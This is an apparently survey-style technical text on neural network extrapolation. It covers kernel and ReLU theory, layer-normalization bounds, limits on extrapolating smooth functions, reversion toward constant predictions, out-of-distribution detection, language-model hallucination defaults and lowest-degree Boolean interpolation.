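A ReLU network without biases is linear along every ray from the origin, whether or not it is in the kernel regime. Multiplying a layer's input by a positive factor t multiplies its output by t, so f(tx) = t f(x) for any weights, width and depth. Kernel theory also predicts the slope along each ray.

Biases bend the line near the data. Treating the bias as an extra input coordinate, one can write the input [tv, 1] as t[v, 1/t]. The factor t comes out as before, and what remains varies smoothly as 1/t goes to zero, so

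f(tv) = at + b + c/t + smaller terms.

The prediction approaches a straight line, now with an intercept, and its gap from that line shrinks as 1/t. In the table's ReLU row, the gap is 0.089 at x = 4, 0.047 at x = 8 and 0.024 at x = 16.

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020; a different group from the one behind *Frequency Principle*) proves a theorem of this kind for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained with the squared loss in the kernel regime. In any direction, the network's slope approaches a constant that depends on the direction and the training data, and comes within ε of it once t is of order 1/ε. The expansion above implies that the slope, averaged over random starts, converges faster, as 1/t², so the theorem's rate is an upper bound.

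Any ReLU network with finitely many units is made of finitely many linear pieces, so it must become linear eventually. Whether this happens close to the data is an empirical matter. Xu and colleagues tested it on ordinary networks with two or four layers and 64 to 512 units per layer, in more than 2,000 combinations of data and training settings. For each one they chose 5,000 random directions, started at the edge of the training region and recorded 100 predictions, going out ten times the range of the training data. They then fitted a straight line to each set of predictions. R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, was above 0.99 in more than 96% of cases. (Their main text has "always", but the appendix gives the exact figure.)

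This is strong evidence that the predictions are linear over long distances, but weaker evidence that the linearity begins at the edge of the training data, because a function that stayed flat for the first tenth of the measured distance and then rose steadily would still have an R² of 0.997. However, the plots of individual networks show the predictions straightening soon after the data end.

The ReLU kernel depends on lengths and angles measured from the origin, so moving the test input far from the data is not equivalent to moving the data far from the test input. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied the second case, where all the training inputs lie extremely far away in one direction and the network makes predictions near the origin. Kim concludes that the prediction there is quadratic, with no higher-order terms.

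With a single training example, one can check this from the kernel. If u is the position along the line toward the data, the prediction is proportional to

1 + πu + 2u arctan u.

Near u = 0 this is 1 + πu + 2u², minus a term of order u⁴. Kim's result is therefore right as an approximation close to the origin, but the higher-order terms don't vanish. Farther out, the curve straightens again. Engineers usually center their data on the origin, so predictions near it don't require extrapolation. They could if a network took calendar years as raw inputs, since the year zero is far from any modern data.

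### When the straight line is the right one

A network that continues in a straight line beyond its training data can only be right there about functions that do the same. Xu and colleagues trained networks on inputs with coordinates between −1 and 1, or a narrower range, and tested them on values up to 10. The networks failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They did well on linear functions and, with suitable settings, on the sum of absolute values, which bends at the origin but is straight in every direction from it.

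A linear target alone isn't enough for correct predictions far from the training data. The paper's second theorem also requires the training data to cover every direction from the origin, as a cube around the origin does. The prediction then converges to the correct linear function everywhere as the number of examples grows. With d input dimensions, 2d examples are enough if they consist of d perpendicular vectors and their negatives. The paper checks this by calculating the kernel predictions for 100 random rotations of this arrangement, and the test error was zero up to rounding.

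Errors on distant inputs were much larger when one coordinate was 0.1 in all the training data, or when some coordinates took only positive values. No method could learn the effect of the fixed coordinate, since the data contain no information about it. The restriction to positive values is more revealing, because ordinary linear regression would still recover the function exactly. A ReLU network can bend at the origin, so data on one side don't determine the slope on the other. In the two-point example, where no training input is negative, the slope is 0.65 far to the right and 0.22 far to the left.

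Guo and colleagues describe a related condition, in which extrapolation fails when a test input has gradient features in directions the training data didn't cover. When they trained a network on the digits 0 to 4, those digits separated into clear clusters in gradient space, but the unseen digits 5 to 9 remained mixed together. In *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) likewise argue that a trained network interpolates well near its data, but that there is no reason to expect it to extrapolate well far away. Their networks solved simple tasks perfectly, but when the task was to recover a shape from its boundary, which is harder, they failed on examples too different from the training set.

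Engineers can widen the range of inputs on which a network predicts correctly by building in the right nonlinearity. Xu and colleagues found that a network with one hidden layer and a quadratic activation extrapolates quadratic functions well. A four-layer network with the same activation doesn't, because the extra layers produce higher powers of the input.

They also studied graph neural networks, which pass information between connected nodes. A standard shortest-path algorithm repeatedly updates each node's distance by adding the length of each connection to the neighbor's distance and taking the smallest result. If the architecture takes the minimum, the trained parts only have to learn addition, which is linear. Networks built this way and trained on graphs with 20 to 40 nodes could extrapolate to graphs with 50 to 70 nodes and longer connections.

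In another task, networks predicted the motion of stars under gravity. With the usual inputs, they failed on unfamiliar masses and distances. They succeeded when the inputs included each star's mass times its relative position, divided by the cube of the distance. That quantity is most of the formula for gravity, so the method requires knowing much of the answer beforehand.

### Bounded outputs with layer normalization

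Ziomek and colleagues prove two theorems about very wide, fully connected networks. If the network uses ReLU or a similar activation and has no layer normalization, there is a finite training set for which the average prediction grows without limit. If it has at least one layer normalization anywhere, the average prediction is bounded for every training set, because Θ(x, x) never exceeds a constant.

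The bound follows in a few steps. Write the kernel as a dot product of feature vectors, Θ(x, x′) = ψ(x) · ψ(x′). The trained function is then f(x) = ψ(x) · β, where β is the shortest vector that fits the n training labels. The length of ψ(x) is √Θ(x, x), which is at most √C. The squared length of β is yᵀΘ(X, X)⁻¹y, which is at most n max|y|²/λmin, where λmin is the smallest eigenvalue of Θ(X, X). A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so

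|f(x)| ≤ max|y| · √(Cn/λmin).

The bound printed in the paper, n√(C max|y|/λmin), can't be right. Kernel regression is linear in the labels, so doubling every label must double the prediction, but it multiplies the printed bound by only √2. For a single training example with label 4 and Θ(x, x) = C everywhere, λmin = C and the printed bound is 2, but the network outputs 4 at the training input. The corrected bound is 4. The error doesn't affect the main conclusion that the output is bounded.

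The bound's usefulness depends on the data. Two nearly identical training inputs make λmin very small, which loosens the bound. With 10,000 examples, C = 1 and λmin = 0.001, the bound is about 3,160 times the largest label, though actual predictions are usually far smaller. A bound this large would certify very little, although Ziomek and colleagues describe the result as a certificate of safety for critical tasks.

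The guarantee also depends on how the network was trained. Even with layer normalization, outputs can be arbitrarily large if one allows every setting of the weights that minimizes the training loss. Any particular network still has bounded outputs if the whole signal passes through a layer normalization, because the normalized values always form a vector of fixed length, and fixed later layers can only turn these into a limited range of outputs. But the limit varies among networks with zero training loss, and no single limit covers them all. Gradient descent from an ordinary random start avoids the weight settings with extreme limits, at least in the kernel regime.

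The experiments used networks with two hidden layers of 128 units, fitted first to a sine wave, a straight line and a quadratic function of one variable. Networks without layer normalization continued the trend from the edge of the training data beyond its range. When layer normalization was added, the outputs soon leveled off, wherever in the network it was placed. This leveling off made predictions worse on the straight-line data.

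The second experiment used 45,730 protein structures. The networks used nine chemical and physical features to predict a measure of how far the atoms were from their positions in a reference structure. The training set contained only proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square angstroms. On larger proteins, R² was 0.50 with layer normalization and 0.31 without it. On proteins within the training range, R² was about 0.60 with it and 0.58 without it.

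Bounded outputs can't be the whole explanation for this gain. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, also gives bounded predictions, since trees output constants beyond the range of their data. Yet it had the lowest R² on larger proteins, 0.27, despite doing as well as any network on proteins of the sizes seen in training.

The third experiment was the age-prediction task mentioned earlier. The network with normalization before the first hidden layer had an R² of 0.47 on unfamiliar ethnic groups, compared with 0.68 on familiar ones. All the networks did about equally well on familiar groups, but the one without normalization did worst on unfamiliar ones. Ages and atomic distances both have natural limits, so a method that avoids extreme predictions has an advantage on both tasks. Avoiding them is also valuable in reinforcement learning, where a network has to estimate the value of actions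 the agent has never tried.

### How far smoothness can carry a correct prediction

These laws describe what a network will predict. A separate problem, from numerical analysis, is how far *any* method could predict correctly given only that the target is smooth. *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions* (Demanet and Townsend, 2016) gives a sharp answer for one input variable.

They assume that the function is analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it around every point. Data are available between −1 and 1, with errors of at most ε. The function must also extend to complex numbers inside an ellipse with foci at −1 and 1, and stay below some size Q there. The ellipse's two semi-axes add up to ρ, so a larger ρ means a smoother function. The best achievable error at a point x > 1 is then roughly

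Q(ε/Q)^α, with α = 1 − log(x + √(x² − 1))/log ρ.

One can check the formula by fitting the data with a polynomial of degree M. At x, the terms the polynomial leaves out contribute an error of about Q(z/ρ)^M, where z = x + √(x² − 1), and this error shrinks as M grows. The errors in the data contribute about εz^M, which increases with M. The two are equal when ρ^M = Q/ε, and substituting this into either one gives the formula.

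The exponent α is the fraction of correct digits that remains after extrapolation. It is 1 at the edge of the data and falls to 0 where the ellipse crosses the real line, at x = (ρ + 1/ρ)/2. Beyond that point, smoothness does not guarantee any accuracy.

For example, take f(x) = 1/(1 + x²). It is perfectly smooth for real x but infinite at the imaginary numbers i and −i. The largest ellipse that avoids these points has ρ = 1 + √2, so the guarantee ends at x = √2 ≈ 1.414. With Q = 1, and leaving out a factor that makes the errors larger near that limit, the formula gives:

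| x | Share of digits kept | Error if the data are accurate to 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | Error if the data are accurate to 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.00000002 | 0.10 |
| 1.2 | 0.29 | 0.00003 | 0.26 |
| 1.3 | 0.14 | 0.006 | 0.52 |
| 1.4 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.93 |

The third column uses the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic, and even then half the digits of accuracy are lost at x = 1.1. A trained network rarely fits its data that precisely, so the last column is more realistic. The true values fall from 0.45 to 0.34 between x = 1.1 and 1.4, so an error of 0.26 is more than half the true value.

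No method avoids this loss of accuracy outside the training interval, because smooth functions can nearly agree on the data and separate soon beyond it. For example, the polynomial 32x⁶ − 48x⁴ + 18x² − 1 stays between −1 and 1 on the training interval [−1, 1]. Adding 0.01 times this polynomial to f changes f by at most 0.01 there, but by 0.07 at x = 1.1 and 0.47 at x = 1.3. Data accurate to 0.01 can't distinguish the two functions. Demanet and Townsend prove that such a pair always exists, so no procedure, linear or nonlinear, can do meaningfully better in general. Beyond a certain number of samples, collecting more doesn't help unless their errors are independent and average out.

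Stronger assumptions about the function extend the range of prediction, but the range still grows slowly as the error shrinks. *Stable soft extrapolation of entire functions* (Batenkov, Demanet and Mhaskar, 2018) studies functions that are analytic everywhere and have limited growth. For the best-behaved of these, the reachable distance is proportional to log(1/ε), where ε is the error, so doubling the distance requires reducing an error of 0.01, for example, to 0.0001.

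Under weaker assumptions, predictions can lose accuracy very quickly with distance. *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation* (Trefethen, 2019) considers functions known to be analytic and bounded only in a strip extending one unit to either side of the line of prediction. The number of correct digits then falls by a factor of ten every 1.47 units, so three correct digits at a distance of 2π require data with 45,000 correct digits. Without any bound on the function's size, even extremely accurate data do not constrain its value elsewhere.

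These are worst-case limits, and actual functions are often easier to extrapolate. *Into the danger zone* (2026), which derives similar limits for deep networks, notes that trained networks in scientific applications often generalize well much farther from their data than pessimistic guarantees imply. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) gives error bounds for a harder case, in which the unseen region is a different physical phase. It also cites evidence that networks trained to satisfy a physical system's governing equations still extrapolate poorly.

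### Predictable and wrong

A network's architecture largely determines how its predictions continue beyond the data, but which continuation is correct depends on the target function. The table below compares simplified versions of the three laws at x = 10: continuing the slope at the edge of the data, holding the value at the edge, and returning to zero.

| Target and training range | True value at x = 10 | Slope continued | Value held | Return to zero |
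| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2x + 1 on [−1, 1] | 21 | 21 | 3 | 0 |
| x² on [−3, 3] | 100 | 51 | 9 | 0 |
| sin x on [−π, π] | −0.54 | −6.86 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/(1 + x²) on [−1, 1] | 0.01 | −4.00 | 0.50 | 0 |

How well each law works depends on the target. Continuing the slope is exact for the straight line and worst for the last two functions. Returning to zero works for 1/(1 + x²) only because that function also approaches zero. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) uses the x² example with ReLU networks. More training data improve the fit inside the interval by putting the bends in better places, but outside it the last linear piece continues. The error of that line is (x − 3)², which is 49 at x = 10 and 9,409 at x = 100.

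A bounded prediction limits how extreme the output can be, which may be what matters for safety. In the robot arm example, a bound could prevent a dangerously high voltage, but a moderate voltage can still move the arm the wrong way. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that a stable extrapolation isn't always correct, and that nobody can say what a good extrapolation would be without further assumptions.

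*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) shows how much depends on those assumptions, using sin x and the ninth-degree polynomial that approximates it around zero. Between −π and π, the two differ by less than 0.01. At x = 10, the sine is −0.54 and the polynomial is about 1,448. A network trained on raw values of x between −π and π fails to continue the sine wave. A network given sin x and cos x as inputs continues it correctly, because every new x corresponds to a point on a circle that the training data already cover. With the same inputs, a network trained on the polynomial would repeat the polynomial's values every 2π. Its predictions outside the training range would be badly wrong, and the training loss would not show this.

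## Classifiers shown increasingly unfamiliar images and text

Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so a photograph can't move far from the training data in a straight line. Images usually become unfamiliar through their content, as when a classifier trained on photographs receives a sketch. A network could ignore such an input. Its best output would then be the optimal constant solution, which is the single output that minimizes the average training loss when given for every input.

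### Drift toward a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, proposed that networks with high-dimensional inputs move toward this output as the inputs become less familiar. They trained networks on eight data sets and tested them on shifted versions of the data. Some shifts were artificial, such as corrupted CIFAR-10 images and blurred faces. Others were natural. Networks trained on photographs were tested on drawings and sketches of the same objects, and networks trained on skin lesion images were tested on images from patients in other countries. The only text data set contained Amazon reviews, and the test reviews were by different people.

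The experiments used three losses, each with its own constant solution, the single output that minimizes the training loss if the network ignores its input. For the cross-entropy loss, it is the frequency of each label in the training data, so 10% each for ten balanced classes. For the squared loss, it is the average label. With the third loss, the network outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian distribution, and the constant solution is a distribution wide enough to cover all the training labels. The predicted variance grew on unfamiliar inputs, as it should if the outputs move toward the constant solution. This helps rule out the simpler explanation that every output shrinks toward zero.

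Kang and colleagues scored unfamiliarity by training a second, simple classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs. The score is the average probability this classifier gives to the correct answer on the test inputs. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. For all three losses, outputs were closer to the constant solution when the score was higher.

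The score measures how easily a test set can be told apart from the training set, which isn't always how difficult it is to classify. A test set of only red cars would score high even if the training set contained many red cars among other things. The evidence for text is much weaker than for images because the researchers amplified the shift by keeping only the Amazon reviews that the classifier got wrong. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone would bring the outputs closer to the constant.

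### Small signals and learned biases

Each layer of a network multiplies its incoming signal by a matrix of weights and adds a bias, which doesn't depend on the input. Kang and colleagues measured both parts in networks that received rotated MNIST digits or noisy CIFAR-10 images. In the later layers, the weighted signal shrank as the rotation or noise increased. This seems to happen because a trained weight matrix responds strongly only to the few directions that signals from the training data mostly occupy. A smaller share of the signal from an unfamiliar input lay in those directions.

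They then calculated what the network would output if the signal at a late layer were exactly zero, leaving only the biases. This output was close to the optimal constant solution. An ImageNet network and smaller networks with and without normalization layers showed the same pattern.

Their theory covers deep ReLU networks and proves less than they measured. It shows that the output collapses if the signal misses a very narrow set of directions at any layer, but it doesn't prove that unfamiliar inputs miss them. It also shows that a bias in the last layer depends only on the labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. The bias therefore matches the constant solution only if those examples have the same mix of labels as the full training set.

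In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) offer a reason why the biases come to hold the constant. They proved that deep linear networks (networks without activation functions) learn the constant solution first if they have bias terms, and they observed the same order in convolutional image classifiers. This fits spectral bias, since a constant is the most slowly varying pattern. Even without bias terms, correlations among the inputs could produce the same early phase. People who learned the task over three days also started by matching the overall frequency of the answers.

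The signal doesn't always shrink. When Kang's group added random extreme pixels to photographs of faces, the internal signals of an age-predicting network grew, and its outputs moved away from the constant toward higher ages. The group suggests that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Outputs also failed to revert to the constant on adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to cause errors. *TAPIOCA* (2026) measured how much one layer, in a linear approximation, lengthened the signals passing through it. The median factor was 1.22 for inputs close to the training data and 8.49 for inputs far from it. Signals often shrink on unfamiliar inputs, but one has to check whether they do in each network.

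### When the constant answer is to abstain

Kang and colleagues used reversion to make a classifier cautious. For each CIFAR-10 image, a network predicts the reward for eleven actions, which are naming one of the ten classes or abstaining. The right class earns +1, a wrong class −4 and abstaining 0. The network trains with the squared loss, so its constant solution is the average reward for each action. With ten balanced classes, any given class is right for a tenth of the images, and the average reward for naming it is

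0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5.

Abstaining is worth 0, so an agent that picks the action with the highest predicted reward abstains once its predictions reach the constant.

It should abstain much sooner. If an unfamiliar image moves every prediction a fraction s of the way from its usual value to the constant, the predicted reward for the right class falls from 1 to 1 − 4.5s, which is below zero once s exceeds 0.22.

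A standard classifier trained with cross-entropy doesn't behave this way, because abstaining is never the correct label in its training data. Its constant solution is therefore a guess among the ten classes. On four data sets, the two methods earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the images became less familiar, the standard classifier still almost never abstained, while the reward predictor abstained more often and out-earned it by a growing margin.

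The agent is cautious because of the rewards and the balance of classes. If one class made up 90% of the training images, the constant solution would predict a reward of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 for naming that class, and an agent that reverted to this solution would give every unfamiliar image that label. If the classes were balanced but the penalty for a wrong answer were only 0.1, the expected reward for a guess would be 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01, and the agent would guess instead of abstaining.

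### Reversion in a Gaussian process

Far from its training data, a Gaussian process with the squared-exponential kernel predicts its prior mean, which may differ from the optimal constant solution. In the two-point example with labels 1 and 2, the prior mean was 0, while the constant that minimizes the squared loss is 1.5. Subtracting the average label before fitting and adding it back afterwards makes the two equal.

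Another way is to add a constant c to the kernel, so that even very distant inputs have some similarity. In the two-point example, the prediction far from the data is then

3c/(1.607 + 2c),

which is 0.83 for c = 1 and 1.49 for c = 100. A trainable bias on a network's output adds a constant of this kind to its NTK, because changing the bias moves the output equally at every input.

Kernel regression can therefore produce reversion, but through a different mechanism from the one Kang's group measured. In kernel regression, the correction learned from the training data fades because the new input has little similarity to the training inputs. In the group's networks, the signal fades because training has fitted the weight matrices to particular directions, which is a form of feature learning that the kernel regime rules out.

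### Classifiers that become more confident

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved the seemingly opposite result that a ReLU classifier's confidence in one class approaches 100% as an input moves away from the origin in almost any direction.

The proof starts from the straight-line growth described earlier. The gap between the score with the steepest slope and the other scores keeps growing with distance. The softmax function converts scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so as the gap grows, the probability of the top-scoring class approaches 1. For two classes whose scores separate by 0.1 per unit of distance, the confidence is 73% at a distance of 10 and 99.995% at a distance of 100. The theorem requires only that no two classes have exactly the same slopes.

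Hein and colleagues also proved that classifiers built from squared-exponential bumps instead approach equal probabilities for all classes far from the training data. For example, a classifier might have ten classes, a length scale of 1 and coefficients that differ by at most 100 in total between any two classes. Every probability is then within one percentage point of 10% at any input more than 3.7 units from all the training data. Equal probabilities are the optimal constant solution only if the classes are balanced.

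The theorem about ReLU networks is compatible with the finding of reversion because the theorem concerns an input's size and the finding concerns its content. Suppose that in a ReLU network without biases, an image with unfamiliar content gives one class a score of 0.5 and the other nine a score of 0. The confidence is 15.5%, close to the constant solution of 10%. Multiplying the image by 20 raises the leading score to 10 and the confidence to 99.96%. Unfamiliar content can make the scores small, but a large enough input turns any difference between them into high confidence.

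*Exactness at Inference* reconciles the two results differently, partly by pointing out that softmax outputs are bounded. This doesn't settle the matter, because the classifiers in Hein's theorem also end in a softmax, and their outputs still approach 100% for one class. The paper also suggests that normalization layers keep networks from diverging, but Kang's group found the same shrinking signals in networks without these layers.

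Separating size from content doesn't remove the whole conflict. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise until the networks were 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for an MNIST network and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network. This pushed pixel values outside the normal range, so the researchers clipped them back. At least 98.7% of the clipped images still received a confidence above 95%. At a factor of 8.1, clipping would leave about seven in eight pixel values at maximum brightness, so the network was confident about new content of ordinary size.

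They also measured confidence on ordinary images from other data sets. The table gives the average probability of the most likely class. The last column shows what that average would have been if the network had reverted completely.

| Network trained on | Familiar test images | Unfamiliar images | Smoothed noise | Constant solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 99.1% | 65.4% (clothing) | 46.3% | 11% |
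| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 80.0% (house numbers) | 82.5% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 57.0% (house numbers) | 61.4% | 1% |

Confidence fell in every case, as the reversion hypothesis predicts, but it stayed far above the constant. On images of house numbers, the CIFAR-10 network's confidence fell less than a fifth of the way to the constant. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers. Confidence can therefore move in the direction reversion predicts but by too little to be useful.

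Training can strengthen the effect. Hein's group trained networks to assign equal probability to every class on noise and on the nearby images where the networks were most confident. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence on images of house numbers fell from 80% to 26%, with no loss of accuracy on familiar images. On photographs from CIFAR-100, which look more like its training data, its confidence was still 76%.

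### Variance as a warning signal

A Gaussian process gives a variance with each prediction, so one could flag an input as unfamiliar whenever its variance is high. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, found that this works with the squared-exponential kernel. With that kernel, the variance is the same everywhere before the model sees any data and falls only near the training inputs, so it roughly shows where the data are.

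The kernels of ReLU networks don't have this property. Without biases, multiplying the input by t multiplies every term of the variance formula by t². Dimming an unfamiliar image to half its brightness therefore halves its error bar, and a completely black image has an error bar of zero, even if the training data contained nothing like it.

D'Angelo and Henning calculated exact variances for an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on pairs of MNIST digits. The most uncertain test digit had a much wider error bar than the least uncertain picture of clothing. Because the variances were exact, this failure isn't just an artifact of approximation. On a simpler problem, Bayesian networks of moderate width showed similar patterns of uncertainty to infinitely wide ones. In *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), networks sampled with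 one of the most accurate methods available became overconfident in unseen regions as their width increased.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs can also conflict with predicting well on them. D'Angelo and Henning compared a squared-exponential kernel with a periodic one on periodic data. The periodic kernel roughly halved the error on withheld data, from 0.029 to 0.014, but its error bars stayed narrow far outside the training range. Narrow error bars are correct there if the pattern continues. Variance measures how much the functions allowed by the prior still differ once the data are taken into account, and those functions can have similar values at an input unlike anything in the data.

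Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of this argument in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A classifier's uncertainty is about which of its known labels to assign, so a classifier of cats and dogs may be confident that an airplane is a dog if the photograph's features clearly favor "dog" over "cat". They tested 14 image classifiers with confidence-based detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images, and on average the detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. For a language model that classifies pairs of sentences, the detectors accepted over 92% of the examples from each of two other data sets. One of these, SNLI, uses the same three labels as the training data, so high confidence may have been justified.

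Li and colleagues also found that a Bayesian classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as its training set grew. More data narrowed the range of plausible weights, which reduced the classifier's uncertainty about every input, including those unlike the new data. Increasing model size improved detection only slowly. Training on examples of unfamiliar images improved most detection results but reduced accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of familiar images.

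Alarms for unfamiliar inputs can use a network's internal features instead of its confidence, but they may fail too if those features shrink. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) tested an alarm that measures how far an input's features are from those of the training data. Artificially halving the length of unfamiliar images' feature vectors made the alarm miss all of them.

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) developed a way to detect unfamiliar data for networks that imitate Bayesian inference on tables. They briefly retrain the last part of the network to contradict its own predictions on a new batch, while also training it to stay correct on familiar labeled examples. These aims conflict if the batch is familiar, so the method flags the batch as unfamiliar when the labeled examples remain easy to fit. The conflict depends on the inner product of the gradients for the batch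 and the labeled examples, so the method in effect tests their similarity under the empirical NTK of the retrained weights.

On 14 data sets, this alarm matched or outperformed 15 others at detecting harmful shifts, and it raised fewer false alarms on harmless ones. The proof that it works covers only extreme shifts and requires a condition that failed on all ten benchmarks where Nguyen and colleagues estimated it. However, they found the predicted difference in gradients on nine of the ten.

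### The default answer of a language model

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text, then fine-tune it on examples of the behavior they want. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) asked what a fine-tuned model does with questions whose answers it didn't learn in the initial training. They proposed that it falls back on the best guess it could make without seeing the question, for the *unfamiliar* examples in its fine-tuning data. That guess can differ from the best one for the whole fine-tuning set.

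They tested this by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions. They measured how unfamiliar each question was by how poorly the model answered it before fine-tuning. In one version of the data, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, the familiar questions kept this even spread, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. On new unfamiliar questions, the predictions of the model trained on the first version approached 25% for each letter, while those of the model trained on the second approached 50% each for B and C. A default based on the whole fine-tuning set would have given A and D some probability.

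Short trivia questions gave a similar result. A model fine-tuned only on correct answers gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A second model, fine-tuned with "I don't know" as the answer to every unfamiliar example, increasingly gave that answer instead. A third model was fine-tuned on just as many "I don't know" answers, but they were assigned to random questions. It gave that answer about equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions, so the number of such examples couldn't explain the second model's behavior.

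Rewards can also determine a model's default response to unfamiliar questions. In one experiment, a correct multiple-choice answer scored +2 and a wrong one −3. With four options, a random guess scores 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75 on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining scored −3 and abstained when abstaining scored 0.

The analogy with image classifiers is only partial, because the test questions came from the same distribution as the fine-tuning questions and were unfamiliar only relative to the first stage of training. The model had already been fine-tuned on many questions it couldn't answer, and had learned a response to them. This required some internal difference between familiar and unfamiliar questions, but the difference didn't have to be a fading signal. Kang and colleagues also showed that models trained to grade answers have similar defaults. If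 all the unfamiliar answers in a grader's training data were correct, the grader gave high grades to unfamiliar answers in general. Graders designed to avoid such overestimates made fine-tuning more effective at reducing factual errors in biographies and plot summaries.

Later work partly supports this. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested language models on concepts that don't exist and found that the models behaved much as they do with rare real concepts, which fits a gradual move toward a default. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) tested models on people absent from their training data and described their hallucinations as overconfident. Models that reverted to the overall frequency of each answer would look less confident.

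*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on programming requests that involved nonexistent software. The models made up details about nonexistent packages for JavaScript's npm registry on 94% of the relevant prompts, but did so for nonexistent Java functions on only 33%. The rates for the largest models were lower, at 87% and 15%. These models clearly don't default to caution whenever something is unfamiliar. The benchmark didn't control what the models had seen in fine-tuning, so it can't show whether the fine-tuning examples caused the difference.

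## Boolean functions with part of the input space left out

It is hard to say exactly which photographs or texts are unfamiliar to a network. The inputs to a Boolean function are easier to classify because each variable has only two values, written here as +1 and −1, so every combination can be listed. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) used such functions for a test they call generalization on the unseen. They train a network on every combination outside a chosen region until it fits them all, then measure its output inside the region. Because no other data is missing, the test isolates how the network fills the gap.

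### Products of inputs and their degree

Every function of d such variables is a sum of products of variables, each with its own coefficient:

f(x) = Σ c_S × (product of the variables in S).

The sum runs over all subsets S of the variables, and the empty subset gives a constant. The degree of a product is the number of variables in it, and the degree of a function is the highest degree among its products. For example, if three voters each vote +1 (yes) or −1 (no), the majority is

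(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2,

which has degree 3.

Degree is analogous to the frequency of a wave. Flipping one of the d variables at random reverses the sign of a product of k of them with probability k/d, so high-degree products change more often between neighboring inputs. A preference for low degree is therefore a discrete analogue of spectral bias.

When a region is missing from the training data, many functions fit the data. If x₁ is always +1 in training, x₁x₂ and x₂ are equal on the training data but have opposite signs when x₁ = −1. Abbe and colleagues define the lowest-degree interpolator as the function that fits the training data with the smallest squared coefficients on the highest-degree products, then on those one degree lower, and so on. There is always exactly one such function, and for the target x₁x₂ + x₁x₃x₄ with x₁ fixed at +1, it is x₂ + x₃x₄. *Learning to Reason with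 Neural Networks* (2022) had already proposed that networks favor low degree when one variable is fixed during training, and Abbe's group extended the idea to other missing regions.

### Two voters who never both vote no

Suppose the first two voters never both vote no in the training data. At least one of x₁ and x₂ is then always +1, so (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) = 0. Multiplying this out gives

x₁x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1, and therefore x₁x₂x₃ = x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − x₃.

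Substituting this into the formula for the majority removes the product of degree 3 and leaves the lowest-degree interpolator:

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2.

| Voters 1 and 2 | Voter 3 | In training data | Majority | Lowest-degree rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| both +1 | +1 | yes | +1 | +1 |
| both +1 | −1 | yes | +1 | +1 |
| one +1, one −1 | +1 | yes | +1 | +1 |
| one +1, one −1 | −1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
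| both −1 | +1 | no | −1 | +1 |
| both −1 | −1 | no | −1 | −3 |

Holding the third vote fixed makes the two errors easier to understand. When x₃ = +1, the rule simplifies to +1, regardless of the other two votes. This is correct throughout the training data, where a yes from the third voter always produces a yes majority. When x₃ = −1, the rule simplifies to x₁ + x₂ − 1. Its value drops by 2 for each of the first two votes that changes from yes to no, so it falls from 1 to −1 when one changes and to −3 when both do. An output of −3 has the right sign, but the result of a vote can only be +1 or −1.

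One can work out both wrong answers from the training data before training any network. The data can't correct these answers, because both rules fit the data perfectly.

### Why kernel regression favors low degree

Abbe and colleagues proved that a random features model, a network with one hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained, learns the lowest-degree interpolator. As the number of hidden units grows, the model approaches kernel regression with the untrained-network kernel from the first section. If all combinations of the variables are equally common, the eigenfunctions of this kernel are the products of variables, and a product of k variables has an eigenvalue of order 1/dᵏ.

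The squared norm that kernel regression minimizes is therefore roughly

Σ c_S² d^(degree of S),

so each extra degree makes a product d times as costly. When d is large, removing a high-degree product is worthwhile even if it requires several new products of lower degree.

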